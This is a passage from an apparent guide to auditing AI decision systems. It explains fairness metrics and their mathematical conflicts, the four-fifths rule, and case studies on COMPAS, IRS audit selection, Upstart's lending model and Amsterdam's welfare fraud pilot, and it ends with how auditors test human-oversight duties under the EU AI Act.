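If a city lists 100 of its AI tools and leaves out 25, a random sample from the list cannot include any of the 25, however large it is. Financial auditors have the same problem with debts that a company never recorded, so they look outside the company's list of debts, for instance by tracing payments made after the end of the year back to the bills behind them. An AI auditor could go through software invoices and network records, and ask staff which tools they use. Invoices would not show free tools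 or tools that staff pay for themselves.

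## How fairness is measured and why the measures conflict

An auditor who has found an AI tool and obtained its records still needs a way to judge whether the tool is fair. Researchers have defined dozens of fairness measures (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023, *The Possibility of Fairness*). Four are enough to show how the same decisions can look fair by one measure and unfair by another.

### Four measures of the same decisions

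Suppose an employer's AI tool screens 100 men and 100 women for a job. The table assumes the auditor knows which applicants would have done the job well, which is rarely possible.

| Applicants | Selected, suitable | Selected, unsuitable | Rejected, suitable | Rejected, unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 women | 24 | 6 | 6 | 64 |

Here 50% of the men and 30% of the women are suitable. These shares are the groups' base rates, and they might differ because, for example, the employer advertised the job where few qualified women would see it.

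| Measure | Question | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | What share of all applicants did the tool select? | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| False positive rate | What share of unsuitable applicants did it select? | 10 of 50 (20%) | 6 of 70 (8.6%) |
| False negative rate | What share of suitable applicants did it reject? | 10 of 50 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Predictive value | What share of selected applicants were suitable? | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |

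Each measure counts a tool as fair if the rate is the same for both groups. This tool passes on false negatives and predictive value, because suitable women and suitable men are equally likely to be selected, and the women and men it selects are equally likely to be suitable. It fails on selection rate, because it selects a smaller share of women than men, and on false positives, because an unsuitable man is more than twice as likely to be selected as an unsuitable woman.

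Audit reports often use more technical names for these measures. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists "demographic parity" for equal selection rates, "equalized odds" for equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, and "predictive rate parity" for equal predictive value.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For the women in the example, it is 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) adopted in 1978.

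Under the guidelines, an employer can still justify a procedure with a low ratio by showing evidence that it predicts or measures job performance. The agencies also usually look at the whole selection process first, and if that shows no adverse impact, they normally do not pursue its individual parts. An AI screening tool with a ratio of 0.6 could therefore escape their attention if later interviews favoured women enough to even out the result, although an auditor who examined only the tool would report the problem.

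The ratio is unstable in small samples. If a tool selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. Even if a tool selected applicants at random, each with a 50% chance, one group's rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time with 10 men and 10 women. This would happen about 11% of the time with 100 of each, and almost never with 1,000 of each. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* provides a model for calculating the chance of finding adverse impact where there is none, and of missing it where it exists.

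In large samples, the rule can be too lenient. If an employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,250 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.85, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the guidelines, agencies may disregard a low ratio that rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and may act on a higher one if the difference is significant both statistically and practically.

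The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts as selection. Suppose a benefits agency's system flags 2% of domestic claimants and 10% of foreign claimants for fraud. If "selected" means that a claim goes through without a flag, the rates are 98% and 90%, and the ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity even though foreign claimants are five times as likely to face an investigation.

### Equal treatment and equal results

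All four measures compare groups. Individual fairness instead requires similar people to receive similar predictions, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains. An auditor can test for it by submitting two job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

A tool can satisfy individual fairness by treating similar applicants alike and still produce unequal results. A tool that rejects everyone with a two-year gap in employment treats men and women with the same history alike, but it will select a smaller share of women if more of them have taken time off to raise children. The employer could equalise the selection rates by lowering the pass mark for women, but then a man and a woman with the same score could receive different decisions. Individual fairness also requires someone to decide who counts as similar, for instance whether a career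 gap is a relevant difference between two applicants.

The US government has moved against using equal results as a standard. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. According to the department, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because an employer could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever its likely intent.

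TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to withdraw the selection standards, but that employers can still be liable under Title VII for practices with unequal effects. Auditors can still calculate impact ratios, but they will need another reason for the 0.8 threshold.

### Why the measures conflict

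An employer or a court usually cannot avoid choosing between fairness measures by building a tool that passes all of them. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a short formula to show why.

Suppose a court uses a tool to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. In a group of n people, a share p reoffends. The tool misses a share FNR of them (the false negative rate), so it correctly flags pn(1 − FNR) people. If its predictive value is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. At a PPV of 0.8, for example, that is one false flag for every four correct ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the n(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

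false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too. Take a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2:

- base rate 0.5: (0.5/0.5) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.7 = 17.5%
- base rate 0.2: (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.7 ≈ 4.4%

People who will not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to get a high-risk label if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. If the label adds 12 months to a sentence, they will serve an average of 1.6 months more than non-reoffenders in the other group.

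The court could equalise the false positive rates, but another measure would get worse. In the group with the higher base rate, lowering the false positive rate from 17.5% to 4.4% while keeping the same predictive value would mean missing 82.5% of reoffenders instead of 30%. Alternatively, the tool could flag more people in the other group until its false positive rate also reached 17.5%. The predictive value in that group would then fall from 80% to 50%, so a high-risk label would indicate a much lower risk there than in the first group. Chouldechova thinks letting predictive values differ may be the best option in at least some cases.

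There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the formula can give both groups the same result. If the tool predicts perfectly, it makes no errors in either group, but this does not equalise selection rates. A perfect version of the hiring tool would select 50 men and 30 women, so the impact ratio would still be 0.6. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recommends checking for unequal base rates before relying on equal selection rates as a criterion.

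In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. Among people with a score of 70%, for example, about 70% in each group should reoffend. The average score of those who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of those who do not. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

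The proof applies to scores from any source, so a court would face the same conflict if it replaced the software with judges. If the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, so meeting them does not make a tool useful.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict explains much of the argument over COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica audited. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, answered that a high-risk label was equally predictive for both groups.

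Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

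### When the records are biased

The formula takes the base rates as given, but the recorded rates may be wrong because courts only know about the reoffenders who were caught. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 90% of reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 36% and 24%, although the true rates are the same. A tool's error rates could therefore be equal in the records but unequal in reality, or the reverse.

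Correcting the data is not easy. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The result looked fair on the usual measures, but they still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies. These studies typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a trait such as race.

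In hiring, an auditor cannot calculate the false negative rate directly, because an employer can see how well the people it hired perform but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. Selection rates can be calculated without this information, which, according to Bargh, is one reason many legal and professional frameworks use them. However, they do not measure whether the tool chose the right people.

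Because records can be biased, an auditor should ask how the organisation recorded its outcomes before accepting that a difference in base rates explains a difference in errors. Such bias does not disprove the impossibility result.

### Whether nearly equal is good enough

The proofs rule out exact equality, which few organisations need. Bell and colleagues argue that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use. They found, in theory and in experiments on five real datasets, that a small tolerance allowed many models to come close to equality on false positives, false negatives and predictive value at once. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a model's outputs to improve several conflicting measures together, with little loss of performance.

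How much a tolerance helps depends on the gap between the base rates. Suppose the false negative rate is 30% in both groups, and the court accepts predictive values of 80% in one and 75% in the other. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the false positive rates are 17.5% and 15.6%, a difference many people would accept. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the false positive rates are 17.5% and 5.8%. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in general, a tool can come close to meeting all their conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

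Approximate fairness is therefore possible when groups differ moderately, and an auditor should not accept mathematical impossibility as an excuse for a large gap. But someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. A gap of two percentage points means that, for every 10,000 people in each group who will not reoffend, 200 more are labelled high-risk in one group than in the other.

### How the choice of measure decides the verdict

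Three auditors could examine the hiring tool's 200 decisions, make no mistakes and still reach different verdicts. The first would compare false negative rates and find no difference between men and women. The second would calculate an impact ratio of 0.6 and report adverse impact. The third would compare false positive rates and conclude that the tool was more lenient towards unsuitable men than towards unsuitable women.

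The purpose of a decision can narrow the choice of fairness measure. False positives do the most direct harm when a flag leads to a penalty, such as a longer sentence or a fraud investigation, but false negatives may matter more when it leads to help. Bell and colleagues give the example of a school that uses an algorithm to offer tutoring to students at risk of failing. The school might want to avoid overlooking struggling students in one group more often than in another, and also to select equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged students. Bell and colleagues recommend discussing the choice with the people the system affects.

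Auditors should agree on the measure and the tolerance before they see the results, so that neither they nor the client can pick whichever measure the tool passes. They should also report the other measures and the base rates where the data allow, so that readers can see what the chosen measure leaves out. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. Good records can therefore support the conclusion that a tool rejected suitable men and women at the same rate, but not that the tool is fair.

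## Weighing efficiency against fairness

When an auditor reports that a tool treats two groups differently, the tool's owner may reply that a fairer tool would perform worse. This is sometimes false, and even when it is true, it doesn't settle how much performance the owner should give up. In other cases, critics object to the tool's purpose, so making it more accurate or fairer would not satisfy them.

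### Three situations in one agency

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims, 2,000 of them from foreign claimants, and can investigate 1,000. The table compares its current AI system with two alternatives.

| System | Errors found | Foreign claimants wrongly investigated | Domestic claimants wrongly investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 300 | 280 of 2,000 (14%) | 420 of 8,000 (5.3%) |
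| Retrained | 300 | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 500 of 8,000 (6.3%) |
| Equalised | 270 | 146 of 2,000 (7.3%) | 584 of 8,000 (7.3%) |

Replacing the current system with the retrained one involves no real trade-off between efficiency and fairness. The agency would find as many errors and wrongly investigate as many people in total, with a smaller gap between the groups. However, 80 more domestic claimants would face a needless investigation.

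Moving from the retrained system to the equalised one would close the gap, but the agency would miss 30 more errors and wrongly investigate 30 more people. An auditor can measure these effects but cannot calculate whether closing the gap justifies them.

A claimants' group might object to all three systems and say that the agency should use its data to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. The table cannot help resolve this dispute about the system's purpose, because all three systems do the same job.

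### What the US tax authority looks for

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used statistical models since the 1970s to help choose which taxpayers to audit. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), Black, Elzayn and colleagues simulated this choice with data from about 72,000 audits. The IRS had picked those taxpayers at random, so the data included people it would never have suspected. Each simulated model could select 0.644% of taxpayers, or about 1.1 million a year.

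Some models predicted whether a person had understated their tax by more than $200. Others predicted the amount.

| What the model predicted | Revenue found | Audits with no significant error | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether (simple model) | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Whether (complex model) | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Whether (complex model, equal error rates for all income groups) | $0.53 billion | 13.6% | $0.15 billion |
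| How much (complex model) | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The complex model that predicted whether people had underpaid was rarely wrong, but it concentrated audits on people with low-to-middle and middle incomes and left out the top fifth of earners. In the random audits, underpayment was most common and largest among the highest earners. Training the model to have equal error rates for all income groups cut revenue by 83%. Predicting the amount underpaid instead shifted audits towards high earners and more than tripled revenue. An auditor who had tested only equal error rates would have concluded that fairness to low earners was very expensive, when the main problem was what the model predicted.

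Although predicting amounts was the better target, it would raise the number of people who went through an audit that found no significant error from about 39,000 to 262,000. The IRS would also have to spend $500 million, four times its estimated average audit budget of $125 million. When Black and colleagues limited spending to that budget and chose audits from the top of each model's list, the audits chosen by predicted amount found only $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for those chosen by predicting whether people had underpaid.

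Under the fixed budget, efficiency again conflicted with fairness. The IRS could find $21.1 billion with $125 million if it always chose the audits with the best predicted return per dollar, but almost all of them would be of lower-income taxpayers. Audits of the highest earners cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which the IRS does by mail. Mail audits look productive partly because the IRS treats an unanswered letter as an admission. Whether fairness reduces revenue therefore depends on the IRS's budget, which Congress sets.

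*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, so the researchers simulated different ways of choosing which of those claimants to audit.

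| How the IRS chooses claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpayment per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Model that predicts overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Model that predicts all underpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

The two models flagged different people because they predicted different things. A model that predicts overclaimed credits tends to flag parents who wrongly claimed a child. Elzayn and colleagues found such errors more often among Black claimants, and think one reason may be that the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. A model that predicts all underpaid tax mostly flags people who hide business income, and those who hide the most are disproportionately not Black.

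Among these claimants, business audits cost the IRS an average of $369.70 each, and other audits $23.09. Business cases would rise from 3% to 93% of audits, which would raise the average cost per audit from about $33 to $345. For the extra $312, each audit would uncover about $4,200 more in unpaid tax, so the change would pay for itself if the budget could grow. With a fixed budget, the IRS could audit only about a tenth as many of these claimants, and would find less unpaid tax in total unless each audit uncovered far more than the average in the table.

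The purpose is also disputed. The US government had listed these credits as a high priority for preventing improper payments, so an official could defend looking for overclaimed credits even if another target would bring in more money. But Congress does not require the IRS to put them ahead of other unpaid tax. An auditor could show what the priority costs and who bears that cost, and ask who at the IRS chose it and why.

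### How much accuracy a lender should give up

Several models may predict about equally well on the same task and still treat groups differently. Companies that defend an unequal model often assume instead that each task has one best model, so that any change must make it worse. Black et al. (2024) consider what the existence of comparable models means for the law, including whether companies have a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives, which are models that serve the same business need with a smaller gap between groups.

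Upstart, a US lending platform, agreed to such a search in December 2020. Its AI model helps lenders decide whom to lend to and at what price, partly by using information about applicants' education. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, worried that using this information disadvantaged people of colour. They and Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

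In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor applied a three-step legal test. It asked whether the model had an unequal effect on a protected group, whether it served a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. The impact ratio for Black applicants was below the monitor's threshold of 0.9, and the monitor assumed that predicting repayment accurately was a legitimate need. The dispute was over how accurate a less discriminatory alternative had to be.

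Upstart measured accuracy with an error score, where lower is better. The score varied with the borrowers used for testing. The monitor calculated a margin of 10 points above and below the existing model's average score and proposed accepting a fairer model if its average fell within that margin. Upstart compared two models on the same groups of borrowers and checked whether one was consistently better.

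A simplified example shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose the existing model scores 470, 485, 500, 515 and 530 on five groups of borrowers, where higher is worse, and the fairer model scores 8 points higher on each. The averages are 500 and 508. The fairer model passes the monitor's test because that difference is within the margin of about 10.6 points around the first average, but it fails Upstart's test because it was worse on all five groups.

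Upstart's method is better at showing whether a difference exists, but the monitor wanted to know whether the difference was large enough to matter to the business. The monitor's margin doesn't answer that question well, because it depends on how much testing the company does. Relman Colfax calculated that the margin would shrink to about 5 points with 15 test groups instead of five, although it thought that figure was probably too narrow. A company should not have to accept a larger loss of accuracy just because it tested less.

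The monitor also tested whether small differences lasted. On held-out loans from the same period as the training data, a fairer model scored 8.9 points worse than a standard one. On loans from early 2019, after that period, it scored 0.4 points worse and did better on two of five subsets. This is some evidence that Upstart might have given up little in practice by using the fairer model. But the experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model, and the monitor had used later loans to decide which variables to remove from the fairer one, which may have improved its results.

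Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, describes an unresolved disagreement between Upstart and the monitor over whether to accept some loss of accuracy for a fairer model. Upstart said that it depended on lenders and investors who were highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that companies would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model if it had to be exactly as accurate as the existing one. It also noted that some lenders accept larger losses of accuracy, and that a company cannot plausibly reject a loss it tolerates elsewhere. Upstart adopted nearly all of the other recommendations and offered its own method, which it said could substantially narrow the gap in approvals, but the monitor did not validate that claim.

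The monitor's legal test reflected US law as of March 2024. Since then the federal government has turned against liability for unequal effects. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove this kind of liability from its rules on equal access to credit. The Justice Department's opinion and the EEOC's vote against the four-fifths rule reflect the same opposition, but concern jobs rather than loans. An auditor can still search for a fairer model, but a US lender now has less legal reason to adopt it.

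### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system from the start. Its AI model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information about each welfare applicant to decide whose application needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the newsroom analysed the model and results that the city shared.

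The city chose a fairness measure that reflected the harm of a needless investigation. The measure compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. In the first test, that share was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

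The developers then gave past cases different weights in training. They gave problem cases more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less weight otherwise, and did the reverse for cases without problems. In the next test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. But when the city used the model on real applications from June to August 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction.

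| Who or what chose the cases | Groups more likely to face a wrong flag |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model, in a test | Men, non-Dutch nationals |
| Corrected model, in live use | Women, Dutch nationals |

In live use, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The correction had also widened a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems.

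Investigations probably increased because the model's threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may have played a part, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. Suppose half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of applicants on average. Even if it treated both sexes alike, one sex's error rate would be at least 22% higher than the other's about one time in ten. The city could have continued the pilot to check, but only by exposing more people to a system that might be biased.

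Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy contract. The work went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision.

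Critics might have opposed the project even if it had produced better results. In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to drop it. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening with an algorithm was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were missing out on benefits.

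The City of Amsterdam promised in its entry in the Dutch algorithm register to determine after the pilot whether the new method was better for its citizens. People who agreed on every error rate could still have disagreed about what "better" meant. The elected city council might have settled the question, but it learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and nobody asked it to vote. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, told reporters that questions such as what counts as bias are "where politics comes in, or ethics".

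### Leaving the choice to the overseers

An organisation might let the people who oversee the system balance efficiency and fairness in each case instead of making one general decision. Researchers in several fields have offered three arguments that human oversight can make decisions fairer.

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) set out the arguments for human oversight. An overseer may correct a biased output, can be held accountable for a decision when a machine cannot, and may show empathy. For example, a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings can extend a deadline that a rigid system would enforce. But they conclude that the EU AI Act only partly supports these hopes. Among other gaps, it lacks provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

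An experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany gives more reason for doubt. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked them to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

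Participants were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. Automation bias does not fully explain these results, because participants often rejected the AI's advice, partly to suit their own preferences.

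In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They saw themselves as representing their employer and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In the hiring task, the generic model was right 91.3% of the time and the fair one 84.5%, though Gaudeul and colleagues did not check these figures on a separate set of applicants. An employer who rewards accuracy and says nothing about fairness is in effect telling its overseers to prefer the generic model.

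### Whether auditors should decide

One argument for letting auditors settle these dilemmas is that managers may favour their own interests and overseers may follow managers. Measurement cannot settle the dilemmas, the argument goes, so somebody must, and auditors know how the system works and have no stake in the result.

Measurement can do more than this argument suggests. The tax simulations showed that one apparent conflict came largely from a poor choice of target, and Amsterdam's pilot showed that its system was not achieving its aims. But no test could determine how many points of accuracy Upstart should give up for a smaller gap in approvals, or whether Amsterdam should screen welfare applicants with an algorithm at all.

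Somebody must decide how to weigh efficiency against fairness, since keeping the present system is also a choice, but that does not make it the auditor's job. Legislators, ministers, company boards and courts regularly make such choices. The difficulty is often that a developer has already made one, for example by choosing what a model should predict, and nobody more senior has noticed.

The claim about auditors' knowledge and independence is the weakest part of the argument. An auditor may know a system's error rates but not how a delayed refund affects a poor family, or which other services an agency would have to cut. Independence protects an auditor's findings from pressure by people with an interest in them, but it also means that the people who bear the consequences of a choice cannot vote the auditor out.

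The main objection to auditors choosing the balance between efficiency and fairness is that they lack a mandate. If an auditor decided that foreign claimants should bear more wrongful investigations so that the agency could find 30 more errors, neither group of claimants would have given the auditor that power. The auditor would also have to judge that decision in the next audit, which creates a self-review threat.

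Auditors already make value judgements, for instance when they decide which errors are material, and defenders can point to this in reply. But materiality concerns what readers need to know. Deciding how a public agency should share out harm is a larger power, and two competent auditors could use it in opposite ways.

A more limited role avoids most of these problems. The auditor exposes the trade-off, checks that someone with authority chose between the options and recorded why, and reports any case where this did not happen. The auditor can still recommend a system that does better on everything the organisation says it cares about, and must still report any breach of the law.

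This role has two weaknesses. Managers can write down their reasons after the system goes live, and a person with full authority can make a cruel choice. The auditor can check whether managers recorded their reasons before launch and whether those reasons match the test results. If the choice was lawful but harsh, the auditor can only make sure that the people able to change it know its effects.

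### What ethics-based auditing can add

Some auditors examine ethics directly. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) defines ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an organisation's behaviour is consistent with predefined ethics principles. The arguments for it are that regular, open procedures support good governance, that examining a system's design early can prevent harm, and that an independent examiner is more objective.

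Ethics-based auditing can be useful where the law does not cover an issue or an organisation's promises are vague. If a bank has promised that its AI will be "fair", an auditor can ask what the bank meant, who is responsible for the promise, and what evidence shows that the bank has kept it. For a thesis, Mökander spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca, which also funded the research, as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit. Mökander concludes that a well-designed audit can help organisations identify and reduce some ethical risks, but has significant conceptual, technical and institutional limits.

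"Predefined" means that someone has chosen the principles before the auditor arrives. If the bank has promised both fairness and the most accurate lending decisions, the auditor can show that the promises conflict but cannot use them to determine the right balance. Mökander also warns that without a shared understanding of what these audits involve, they may give a false sense of security.

### A procedure for the auditor

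An auditor of the benefits agency in the earlier example could proceed as follows.

1. Establish what the system is for. Ask who set its purpose, what exactly the model predicts, and whether that matches the purpose. A model that predicts small paperwork errors may be a poor tool for finding fraud.

2. Agree on the measures before seeing the results. These should include the errors found, the cost, and the wrongful investigations in each group, along with any legal limits.

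3. Ask for alternatives. The agency should have compared its system with other targets, models and thresholds, and with caseworkers who decide without AI. If it has not, the auditor reports that and tests what the available access allows.

4. Look for improvements that cost nothing on the agreed measures. Here the retrained system finds as many errors as the current one with a smaller gap, so the auditor can recommend it, while reporting that 80 more domestic claimants would face a needless investigation.

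5. State the remaining trade-off in terms that a non-specialist can judge. Equalising the two groups would mean 30 more missed errors and 30 more wrongful investigations per 10,000 claims. If an average error costs the agency €2,000, the missed errors come to €60,000. The auditor should also say how uncertain these figures are.

6. Find out who made the choice. The auditor checks that this person or body had the authority to make it, saw the figures, heard from the people affected, and recorded reasons at the time. A developer's note that "the model performed best" would not be enough.

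7. Report the result without taking over the decision. If a minister chose the retrained system for recorded reasons, the report describes the choice and its consequences. If nobody chose, that is a finding in itself, and the auditor sends it to the body that can decide. Objections to the system's purpose go to the same body, and the auditor does not turn them into a technical problem.

8. Check the system again in live use. The agency should decide in advance which results would make it change or stop the system, and what would replace it. The auditor then compares the live results, including those for groups that the correction did not target, with the figures on which the decision-maker relied.

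## Auditing AI for compliance with the law

Legislators have already made some of the choices that auditors lack a mandate to make. If a law requires human oversight of hiring tools, an auditor can use that requirement as the criterion instead of working out what a company meant by "responsible AI". But laws cover many situations in few words, so an auditor usually has to interpret the wording before testing anything.

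### Turning a legal duty into a test

Suppose an auditor has to find out whether a company ensures human oversight of an AI tool it uses to reject job applicants. The auditor first establishes who is responsible for what. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A provider can meet its duty while a deployer fails to meet its own, for instance by giving the task to a trainee who has no permission to reverse a rejection.

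The auditor then has to turn each word of the deployer's duty into a question that evidence can answer.

| Word | Question to settle | Evidence | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign | Does every rejection have a named overseer? | Staff rotas compared with the tool's log | The tool rejected people at weekends, when nobody was on duty |
| Competence and training | What must overseers know about the job and the tool? | Training records, wrong rejections planted as a test | Overseers do not recognise a fault described in the tool's manual |
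| Authority | Can overseers reverse a rejection themselves? | System permissions, interviews, past reversals | Managers routinely cancel reversals |
| Support | How much time does a proper check take? | Time spent on each case | Targets allow ten seconds per application |

The law does not answer some of these questions. For example, if the auditor plants 20 wrong rejections and the overseers catch 12, the AI Act does not specify whether 60% is enough. The auditor can consult regulators' guidance, technical standards and legal advice, but should set the threshold before the test and state it in the report. A court is not bound by the audit and may later interpret the duty differently.

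More precise duties are easier to test, but passing the test may be weaker evidence of effective oversight. When a system identifies people by their faces from a distance, the AI Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An auditor can count the confirmations but cannot tell from the count whether the second person studied the images or simply agreed with the first.

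An auditor also has to distinguish a breach from a lack of evidence. If the company has deleted the tool's logs, the auditor cannot tell whether anyone was on duty when it rejected an applicant. The auditor should then conclude that they could not determine compliance on oversight. The deletion may break a different rule, because the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

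Finally, the auditor has to judge how much a single failure matters. If one of 60 sampled rejections had no overseer because an employee was ill, the company may still have complied in all material respects. But if it had no overseer because the software doesn't send night-time applications to overseers, the fault affects everyone who applies at night.

### Audits, certificates and conformity assessments

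A company that says its AI "has passed an audit" might mean any of four assessments, and their conclusions are not interchangeable.

| Assessment | Who performs it | What a favourable conclusion means | Required in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Internal, outside or public-sector auditors | The organisation met stated duties during a stated period | Only where a law or contract requires it |
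| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | A certification body | The organisation has a management system for AI that meets the standard | No, it is voluntary |
| AI Act conformity assessment | The provider or, for some systems, an outside body | The system met the Act's requirements when assessed | Not yet for high-risk systems |
| Digital Services Act audit | An independent organisation that the platform pays | The platform complied with the duties examined | Yes, yearly, for the largest platforms and search engines |

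ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it, how the organisation assesses risks and how it corrects problems. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller check each year. The certifier examines the organisation's processes and does not approve individual AI systems. A certificate may also cover only part of an organisation. For example, a bank may have one for the team that builds its chatbot, while its personnel department uses a hiring tool that the certifier never examined.

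A conformity assessment examines a particular system before the provider sells it or puts it into service. For most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, the technical documentation and how it designed the system, then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Nobody independent examines the system, so this is not an audit in the usual sense.

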